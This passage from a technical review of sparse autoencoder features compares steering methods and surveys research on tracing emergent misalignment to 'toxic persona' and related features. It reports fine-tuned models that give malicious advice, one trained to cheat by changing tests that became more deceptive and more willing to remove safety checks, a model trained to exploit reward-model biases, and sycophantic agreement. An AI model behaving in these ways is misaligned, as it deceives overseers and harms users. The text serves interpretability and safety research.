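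They tested these features on Gemma 2 9B with AxBench's instructions and scoring, using SAEs with 131,000 features, about ten of them active per token. They clamped each feature at strengths from 100 to 575 in raw units and chose the best strength for each. On several of the sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher.

Better labels explain part of the improvement but probably not all of it. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels, most likely because "baseball" is easier to understand and include than a typical automatic label. But when Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the old labels, the features their method had selected still steered better than random ones. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as using one strength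 for all features, which would have put SAEs at a disadvantage.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags, where it might have improved as prompting did. They also kept only the pairings that matched best, so they tested SAEs on concepts that the dictionary covers well. Wu and colleagues fixed the concept first and then looked for a feature, which is closer to what a user has to do. This difference may be why labelled data helped in one study and not in the other. The Stack Exchange results show that a dictionary contains some features that steer well and have accurate labels, but not that it contains one for a concept chosen in advance.

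Prompting seems to have stayed ahead mainly because its answers followed the instruction better and were more fluent. The selected features nearly matched prompts in the ratings of how well the answers included the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train these models to respond to prompts, whereas clamping a feature disturbs the model. They call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

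They also found answers on the right topic that the judging model had rated 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat more generous ratings than the model on some measures, but there was no clear sign that the model's ratings favoured one steering method over another.

### What labelled data does to the case for SAEs

SAEs were originally attractive because they find directions without anyone choosing concepts or labelling examples. Jørgensen and Hansen's method gives up part of that advantage, since it needs at least 50 tagged posts per concept and many others for contrast. Anyone with that much labelled data could use it to train a direction or a LoRA. In AxBench, 144 examples per concept were enough for both. Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating each example at less than $0.00006, or under one cent for all 144.

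Part of the advantage remains, because the labels select and name features without changing their directions. A direction trained on a small dataset can pick up that dataset's quirks, such as the style of the model that wrote the examples. An SAE feature is learned from a much larger and more varied body of text, so if it matches a tag and also makes the model write about the tag's subject, two fairly independent kinds of evidence support its label. Jørgensen and Hansen see this as the main use of their results, for researchers who want to know what a feature represents. It is less relevant to someone who only wants to steer the model toward a topic such as baseball.

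Methods that select features by their effect on the output, such as Arad and colleagues' filter, don't need labelled data. Anthropic researchers reported in a preliminary note of May 2026 that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

If more interpretable features also steered better, developers could improve steering by making SAEs more interpretable. To test whether they do, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs, covering five types at six levels of sparsity on each of three models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, with 50 to 820 active per token.

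Wang and colleagues tested whether more interpretable SAEs also steer better. They measured interpretability with automatically written and tested labels, and steering by applying AxBench's scoring to 100 features from each SAE. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of SAE pairs where the two measures agree on which SAE is better, minus the share where they disagree. It was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

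The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54, and slightly negative among SAEs with about 520 active features. But each of these groups had only 15 SAEs, and the negative correlation could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way to choose features, based on how much turning up a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.2 normally and 0.6 with the feature turned up, the negative logarithm of that probability falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They ranked features by the size of this change, in either direction, and tested groups of high-ranking ones. The table shows average steering scores.

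| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Arad and colleagues' output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method scores 13% to 41% higher than the output score. Wang and colleagues give the improvement as 52.52%, but this is the difference in percentage points between the two methods' average gains over no selection. The advantage was also less consistent than they suggest. The new method did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE type, but for one type on Gemma 2 9B it scored 0.143, compared with 0.389 for the output score. Some of the gain may come from choosing after seeing the results, because they measured how well several groups of features steered and kept the best group for each SAE.

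After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An SAE's interpretability score therefore barely predicts how well its features steer, even among those that strongly affect the output.

One likely reason is that interpretability scores test only the encoder, whereas steering uses only the decoder direction. A feature can be active on the right texts and still have a direction that barely changes the output, or changes it in an unexpected way.

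This result concerns averages over whole SAEs, so it doesn't rule out choosing individual features by how well their labels fit. Jørgensen and Hansen's features steered nearly as well when chosen only by their match with the tags, without the output score. They also found that sparser SAEs weren't much better for steering.

### Comparing methods at equal strength

A comparison of steering methods also depends on how strongly each one is applied. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task when added at each of four lengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but steered towards an unrelated task when added together. The first result shows that increasing a vector's length can change its effect, not just strengthen it. However, all these vectors were trained to produce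 such effects, so they are not evidence that ordinary features behave this way.

An SAE's encoder does not find the best-fitting strengths for its features, as the activation (3, 1) illustrated earlier, and a slower search can fit them better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, asked the narrower question of whether the refitted strengths affect the model in the same way as the encoder's when the dictionary and chosen features stay the same.

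Researchers used pairs of sentences whose grammar requires one to continue with "is" and the other with "are". For a fixed group of 12 features in Llama 3.1 8B, they calculated how the feature strengths differed between the two sentences and added the corresponding change to one sentence's activations. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the other sentence's verb. It succeeded on 175 of 304 new test inputs when using the feature strengths calculated by the encoder.

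The refitted strengths produce a change of a different size from the encoder's, so Zhang and colleagues rescaled it in two ways. When they matched the total length of the two changes, the refitted version failed on 11 of the 175 inputs where the encoder's version had succeeded, and succeeded on one where the encoder's version had failed. When they instead matched the overall effect on the model's next-token probabilities, the two versions agreed on every input. Refitting the strengths therefore seems to matter sometimes or not at all, depending on the rescaling rule.

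Neither rule is clearly right. Matching the effect on the probabilities uses the same outputs that decide success, so the matching itself produces some of the agreement. When Zhang and colleagues left the two answer words out of the matching, the versions' effects were still more similar than without rescaling in the tests of "is" and "are", but less similar in the tests of "himself" and "herself". On a small set of those gender tests, matching the length of the change separately at each token gave the closest agreement.

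This study compared SAE interventions with one another, not with prompts or LoRA, but AxBench's results also depend on what is held equal. AxBench tests every steering method at the strength that scores best according to one judge and one formula. This is reasonable for someone who wants the highest combined score, but someone who could accept only a tiny loss of fluency would want to compare methods at that loss, and might rank them differently. Wu and colleagues checked part of this by varying the strength. ReFT-r1 was best at including the concept at any given level of instruction following, so its lead over SAE features does not depend on the strength that the benchmark selects. Prompts and LoRA had no adjustable strength in AxBench, so an equal-strength comparison with them is harder to define.

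### Steering with ordinary neurons

Difference of means and LoRA need examples, so SAEs could still be the best source of steering directions for people who have none. Work on individual neurons now casts doubt on this. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so a language model already contains hundreds of thousands of candidate steering vectors without further training.

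Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested these vectors in open-weight models as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the texts that activate them most, automatic descriptions and estimates of each neuron's contribution to the output. The chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, without a trained dictionary or labelled examples.

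This is surprising, because SAEs were built to address the problem that neurons respond to unrelated things. Part of the explanation is that earlier work mostly described neurons by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". The automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

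It also matters less for steering than for monitoring if a neuron is active on unrelated texts. The person steering decides when to add the neuron's vector, so only the vector's effect matters. A monitor that relied on the same neuron could raise false alarms on those texts.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, reached a similar view of neurons using a different method. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than those in AxBench. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on relatively few neurons at any moment. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, and short descriptions of them were enough to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. These results support the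 claim that people can find and describe useful neurons, but they do not test steering.

### Where features may still have an edge

A lack of labelled examples is a weaker reason to use an SAE than it was in 2023, because a language model can write examples of almost any concept a person can describe. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, recently improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by editing its weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to steering. Astra found that the small model kept repeating itself, wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and built a direction from them. These invented texts worked substantially better than the small model's real answers. Features are more likely to help when nobody can describe the behaviour well enough to write examples or a prompt.

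An SAE also provides directions for many concepts from one training run, which is convenient for a tool that offers users thousands of controls or a researcher who wants to try many changes quickly. However, Wu and colleagues trained directions for all 16,000 concepts in one Gemma Scope list with both ReFT-r1 and difference of means, and report better performance than SAEs at lower cost. Researchers can add concepts to such a collection without retraining the rest, whereas an SAE's dictionary is fixed once training ends. Changing many concepts in the same text is a separate problem. Hewitt's pair of vectors suggests that two directions that work separately may do something else together, so every combination is worth testing.

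Features may have an advantage when the aim is to suppress something only in particular situations. Each feature has a rule for when it is active, so a developer can intervene only on the tokens where the concept appears. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment on stopping models from using regular expressions, a notation for searching text, in the code they write. SAEs gave the best trade-off between suppressing the behaviour and preserving the model's abilities. AxBench only tests adding concepts, so its rankings may not apply to suppression tasks like this one.

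Features have a clearer advantage over LoRA than over prompts when people need to see what was changed. Clamping a feature changes one direction by a known amount, and people can look up the texts that activate the feature. LoRA changes many weights together, and people cannot tell what the model has learned by reading them. A prompt is also readable, but it does not show which internal computations it affects.

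Other directions are also becoming easier to interpret. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to take any direction in another model's residual stream and write texts that strongly activate it. The trained model identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as an existing tool that describes activations in words, and anyone can check its texts by running them through the original model. When LoRA training had given a model a hidden behaviour, this method also recovered the behaviour more often than a search through existing text did. A developer can therefore build a direction by difference of means and inspect it afterwards without using an SAE, which can give a badly wrong interpretation of such vectors.

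## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to the features that caused it

Debugging starts from a behaviour that someone has already seen, such as a model advising a user to rob a bank, and asks what inside the model produced it. Searching for problems that nobody has noticed yet is a different task. A feature can be connected to a known behaviour in three ways, and each needs its own test:

| Claim about the feature | Test |
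|---|---|
| It is present | The feature is active when the model behaves badly |
| It can cause the behaviour | Turning the feature up makes the behaviour more common |
| It did cause the behaviour | Removing the feature where the behaviour occurred makes the behaviour less likely |

A feature can be active during an unwanted behaviour, and be capable of causing it, without having caused it in that case. Steering establishes only that a feature can cause a behaviour, and much of the work on debugging tries to establish that the feature did cause it in the case being investigated.

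### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers about one narrow subject can make it behave badly on many others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original model suggested freelancing and selling valuables. The fine-tuned model's first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

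Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to explain the effect with an SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of about 6,000 examples. Each dataset contained either insecure code or wrong answers in one of eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. All of these datasets produced emergent misalignment, but matching datasets of correct answers did not. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical actions, and measured how often the model gave such answers to 44 prompts.

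This is a good test for debugging because the training data don't obviously explain the result. Wrong answers about brake pads, for example, don't mention robbing banks. Wang and colleagues hoped the features that changed during training would show what the model had learned.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing compares a model's features before and after training to see which ones changed. Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. They then proceeded in four steps:

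1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and calculated how much each feature's average strength had changed.
2. They ranked the features by increase and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features, tried a range of strengths for the 40 that produced the most misalignment, and kept the ten most effective. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
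4. They interpreted the ten features from the texts that activated them most and the words they promoted.

The second step finds features that are more active in the misaligned model, and the third tests which of these can cause misalignment. The third step requires generating and grading many answers for every feature, so the ranking in the second step first has to narrow 2.1 million features to a manageable number.

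The most effective feature ranked tenth. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a captured fighter pilot joking about shooting at crowds. In conversations with chatbots, it was most active on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

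Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give answers in the style of a comically evil character. Turning it down made the fine-tuned models less misaligned, but by very different amounts. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, whereas one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. No single feature reproduced the pattern of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models, so the toxic persona feature is at most a large part of the explanation.

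Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen the toxic persona feature. They turned the feature up in the original model and measured how well the model then predicted the training answers. The prediction loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Because training reduces this loss, training on bad answers tends to strengthen the feature. A stronger feature makes wrong advice about cars more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to say other things a toxic character would say.

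An incomplete dictionary is more of a problem for the search for causes than for the steering that follows. A cause that has no feature in the dictionary cannot appear in the ranking. This dictionary is only about an eighth the size of the one Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4, and even that one left a good deal unexplained.

### Early warning and repair

Developers could use the toxic persona feature to detect misalignment before it shows in tests. Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest. They also trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment first appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already clearly more active when 5% was bad.

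In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on programming answers that cheated, for example by changing the tests meant to check the code. This model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but other evaluations showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a comparable model trained on honest answers.

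These results are promising, but Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and a different problem might not activate it. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on some human-written datasets, it gave a mixture of garbled and misaligned answers, yet the toxic persona feature was not very active. They think this is a separate effect from emergent misalignment, and a monitor that relied on this feature would miss it.

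The misalignment was easy to repair and doing so did not require the SAE. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though health is unrelated to code.

The features add some information about how complete the repair was. After the model was trained on health advice, its toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its original level. This model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had therefore suppressed the broad misalignment without fully undoing the original training.

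### Features that weaken

Ranking features by how much their activity rose misses those that training weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, applies the same method to the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. Many of those that could restore good behaviour related to answering questions or giving advice.

The feature whose activation fell most was also the most effective at reducing misalignment. It was active on clear explanatory writing and, in conversations, most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the follow-up calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Turning it up brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept incoherent answers below 1%. Turning up any of the other restoring features made the answers less coherent.

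However, turning down many of these features in the original model had little effect. Steering the toxic persona and similar features could either cause or reduce misalignment, while steering the assistant features could mostly only reduce it. The follow-up therefore describes the persona features as active drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protective.

The evidence that losing the protective features contributed to the misalignment is weaker than the evidence that restoring them helps, because pushing a model strongly towards neutral, practical advice might suppress malicious answers whatever had caused them.

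### How far the explanation holds in other models

Researchers outside OpenAI have found similar features in smaller open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on good and bad advice about medicine, law and security. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out features that had changed only because of the subject. They read the labels of the 200 features that had risen most for each subject and chose about 30 candidates per model to steer with.

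| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Features chosen at random from the same top 200 almost never caused misalignment, so the labels were useful for choosing candidates. But most candidates with suitable labels also failed to cause it, and how much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model. A large change is therefore a reason to suspect a feature, but does not show that it caused the behaviour.

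The same experiments test whether features that cause misalignment when turned up were also responsible for it in the fine-tuned models. If they were, turning them down there should reduce it. Turning down the most effective of these features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reduce misalignment consistently across subjects. Turning weakened features back up often worked well, as in OpenAI's follow-up. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, turning up a feature for the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

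Removing features is a more direct test than pushing them below zero. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) switched off ten suspicious features at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen2.5 7B. Misalignment fell significantly in both models and the answers stayed coherent, so some of these features did contribute to it. Some misalignment remained, and the researchers concluded that the features "do not capture the full story". They were also surprised that the Llama features had become more active in a model trained on good advice, though less than in the misaligned one.

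Another way to test a suspected cause is to block it during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose a small set of features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice again, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction. If a harmful feature has a strength of 2 in the original model and 5 during training, the penalty is proportional to (5 − 2)², or 9. If its strength falls to 1, there is no penalty.

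Across six subjects, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on, only about 4% less reliably. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning spreads misalignment largely through these features. When training continued for much longer, though, the misalignment returned, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that other features or layers had begun to produce it. A partial list of features can therefore include the ones training usually relies on but miss others that can produce the same behaviour.

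A similar result is possible without an SAE. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran Qwen2.5 14B on identical answers that followed an instruction describing the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. The main directions of these differences formed a small subspace that existed before any harmful training.

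Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which BLOCK-EM mostly preserved. The two studies used different models and tests, so this difference is only weak evidence that intervening on individual features is more selective. Nadaf also had to suspect that recklessness was relevant, whereas Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona using their ranking. Wang and colleagues report faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods for finding directions.

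### Estimating which features did cause an answer

Model diffing needs two closely related models, and it may miss a feature that causes the behaviour but hasn't changed much. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) avoid both problems in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* by estimating how much each feature contributed to particular answers from a single model.

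Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt and d a feature's direction, with length one. The activation extends a distance p = a·d along that direction. To remove the feature's influence, they would replace p with its average over many prompts, p̄ = ā·d, where ā is the average activation. Let L be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer it wrote. The feature's contribution is the amount by which L would rise:

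ΔL = L(p̄) − L(p)

If L rises, the answer has become less likely, so the feature was helping to produce it. Measuring this exactly would require a separate run of the model for every feature, which is too expensive with 2 million of them. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats L as a straight line near p, gives an approximation:

L(p̄) ≈ L(p) + (p̄ − p) × L′(p)

Here L′(p) is the slope of L as the activation moves along d. If g is the gradient of L, which lists how L responds to a small change in each entry of the activation, then this slope is g·d. Substituting it and subtracting L(p) gives the attribution:

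attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The gradient g is the same for every feature, so one backward pass through the model is enough to estimate all the contributions.

In the earlier example, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give p = 2.6. If the average activation is (1, 0), then p̄ = 0.6, and the feature is 2 above its average. If the slope is −0.3, the attribution is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and removing the feature would multiply the answer's probability by about e^(−0.6), or 0.55. A second feature with a steeper slope of −0.9 that is exactly at its average would have an attribution of zero. Turning it up would make the answer much more likely, but it did not help produce this answer. A method that used the gradient alone would rank the second feature above the first.

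The approximation fails when the slope changes between p and p̄. Suppose L is 0.1 whenever p is above 2, but 2.1 when p is 0.6. The slope at 2.6 is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though removing the feature would raise L by 2. This happens when a feature is so strong that small changes in it don't affect L. Integrated gradients handles such cases by averaging the slope at several points between p and p̄, which takes more computation.

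As a simplification, the formula also measures a feature by how far the activation extends along the feature's direction, ignoring the SAE's encoder. It can therefore credit a feature at a token where that feature is inactive in the SAE. It can also credit two features with similar directions for the same effect.

Many features help to produce any answer, for example by keeping it grammatical. To isolate the ones behind a bad answer, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and took the difference between each feature's attributions for the two. This difference estimates how much the feature pushed the model towards the bad answer. Because the prompt is the same, (a − ā)·d is identical for both answers and only the gradient differs. They averaged the difference over the prompt's tokens and then over many pairs of answers. The calculation leaves out the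 answer's tokens, so it would miss a cause that first appears while the model is writing.

### Two behaviours and one feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first tested the method on a model that developed emergent misalignment after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. Many of these features promoted words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". They then tested a second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs and again selecting 100 features.

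In both cases, the researchers compared the features chosen by attribution with the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They used features from each set to steer the misaligned model away from the behaviour and the aligned model towards it. More of the features chosen by attribution worked in each direction, and their average effect was larger. Attribution also needed only one model and a small number of paired answers.

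The same feature ranked first in both cases. It was most active on heated political arguments and promoted words such as "outrage", "unacceptable" and "revolt", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. Of all the features they tested, it was the most effective at causing either behaviour. Turning it up increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement with the user by 40%.

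A person choosing features by label would probably not have connected inflammatory politics with excessive agreement. The SAE pointed to this possible connection, and it did not need to describe most of what the activations contained to do so.

The steering results show that the provocative feature can cause the behaviour, but they do not fully confirm that it caused the original answers. An attribution is the slope multiplied by how far the feature is above its average, and steering upwards mainly tests the slope. The claim that the feature caused the original answers therefore relies more heavily on the linear approximation. Sampling new answers to the original prompts with the feature set to its average would test that claim directly, and would take little compute for one feature.

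### Following a chain of causes

An attribution score indicates that a feature contributed to an answer, but not what activated the feature or how its effect reached the output. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 to trace these steps for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

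The graphs use a cross-layer transcoder, like those in Gemma Scope 2. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a model whose steps people can try to read, but which doesn't copy the original accurately. The best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that excluded the easiest tokens.

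Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the missing part of each MLP's output for each prompt, as error nodes. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original model. The resulting model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

With attention fixed, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a connection weight. The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive an input of 5, made up of 2.5 from features for Texas, 1 from features for capital cities and 1.5 from error nodes. The first two can be traced back to earlier features and eventually to words in the prompt. Error nodes have no inputs, so the 30% that comes from them can't be traced any further.

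Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts that most influence the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and cuts the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. To test the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". Because the change had the predicted effect in the original model, it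 supports the intermediate step even though the error nodes remain unexplained.

In an example closer to debugging, researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The model had features representing these biases, but the graph showed only a weak path from them to the answer. Stronger paths came from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, which suggests that training had also built in a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. Turning the bias features down still changed the answer to "vegetables", so they did influence it, but someone who had tested them only by steering could easily have missed the stronger paths.

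These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For safety audits, Lindsey and colleagues warn of "a very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that matters. Failing to find a suspicious path is therefore weak evidence that none exists, although a path that holds up when tested in the original model is good evidence of a cause.

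### A simpler comparison of activations

Researchers may be able to tell what a model was fine-tuned on without using features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. Although the texts were unrelated, the average difference at each position still revealed the subject of the fine-tuning.

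The Activation Difference Lens takes the average differences in activations between the original and fine-tuned models and lists the words each difference most promotes. It also adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model then writes. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". With the difference added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with advice on tripling one's risk to make returns.

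To measure how informative this was, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 models had been trained to do. The agent could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only talk to the models, even with 50 prompts. The lens requires no SAE and none of the training data, so it is a demanding baseline for any SAE method for identifying the subject of fine-tuning.

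However, it answers a narrower question than Wang and colleagues did. Learning that a model was trained on financial advice does not explain why it became malicious on other subjects. The toxic persona feature offers an explanation for this spread, and researchers can inspect the texts that activate it separately from the fine-tuned model. Six of the 33 models had emergent misalignment, and the agent reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of them without sending prompts of its own. The 91% and 39% figures compare the lens with conversation alone, so they do not show how the lens would compare with an agent that has SAE features.

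A more serious concern is that the models researchers use for these tests may be easier to diagnose than models trained on broader data. Minder and colleagues think the traces are so clear because narrow training data share one subject, which the model learns to represent even where it is irrelevant. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left few traces or none.

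Emergent misalignment usually comes from the same sort of narrow training, so it may also be an unusually easy case for model diffing with SAEs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for a known, easily measured behaviour after brief training, when it was probably among the largest changes in the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect differences in feature activity to be a poorer guide to causes when training is broader and changes more behaviours at once. Attribution may work better after such training because it compares good and bad answers from the same model, but someone must first have noticed the bad answers.

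## Using features to find problems nobody has named

Discovery begins with an open question about a model or dataset, such as whether anything is wrong with it. People can't label examples of a problem they haven't identified, so they can't train a probe to find it and measure how often the probe is wrong, as they can when detecting a concept chosen in advance.

A discovery method proposes candidates for people to check, so it can be useful even if most of them are wrong. Suppose an SAE finds 50 suspicious features, of which 45 are irrelevant, and each takes ten minutes to check. Researchers would find five real problems in a little over eight hours. A monitor with the same error rate would be much less useful, because people would have to keep checking false alarms for as long as the model was in use.

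When the goal is to discover problems, a feature missing from the dictionary is more serious than a misleading label, because checking can catch the label but can't reveal a problem the method missed.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain why the evidence on SAEs looks contradictory. SAEs lose to simpler methods on tasks where someone specifies the concept in advance, such as steering in AxBench, but have done well on tasks where the goal is to find the concept. They therefore argue that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are worse than other methods at acting on known ones. A concept is "unknown" in this sense if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it answers the question. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

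The paper's main example is a hypothesis-generation method that Rajiv Movva, a co-author, had developed with others. It trains an SAE on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts) and selects the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks. A language model then describes each selected feature, and the description becomes a hypothesis. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

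Once researchers have put a hypothesis into words, they can test it without the SAE. For example, they can have people or a language model label headlines for surprise, then check whether the surprising ones get more clicks. This test would still work if the original feature missed half of the surprising headlines, whereas a monitor built on that feature would fail to detect half of its targets.

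The test needs new data. If researchers compared 100,000 features with clicks and accepted any relationship that had at most a 1% probability of arising by chance, they would expect about 1,000 false discoveries even if no feature was related to clicks.

Researchers have used the same approach to study language models and their training data. In one comparison of two sizes of the open model OLMo 2, the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Movva and others also examined the human judgements used to train chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

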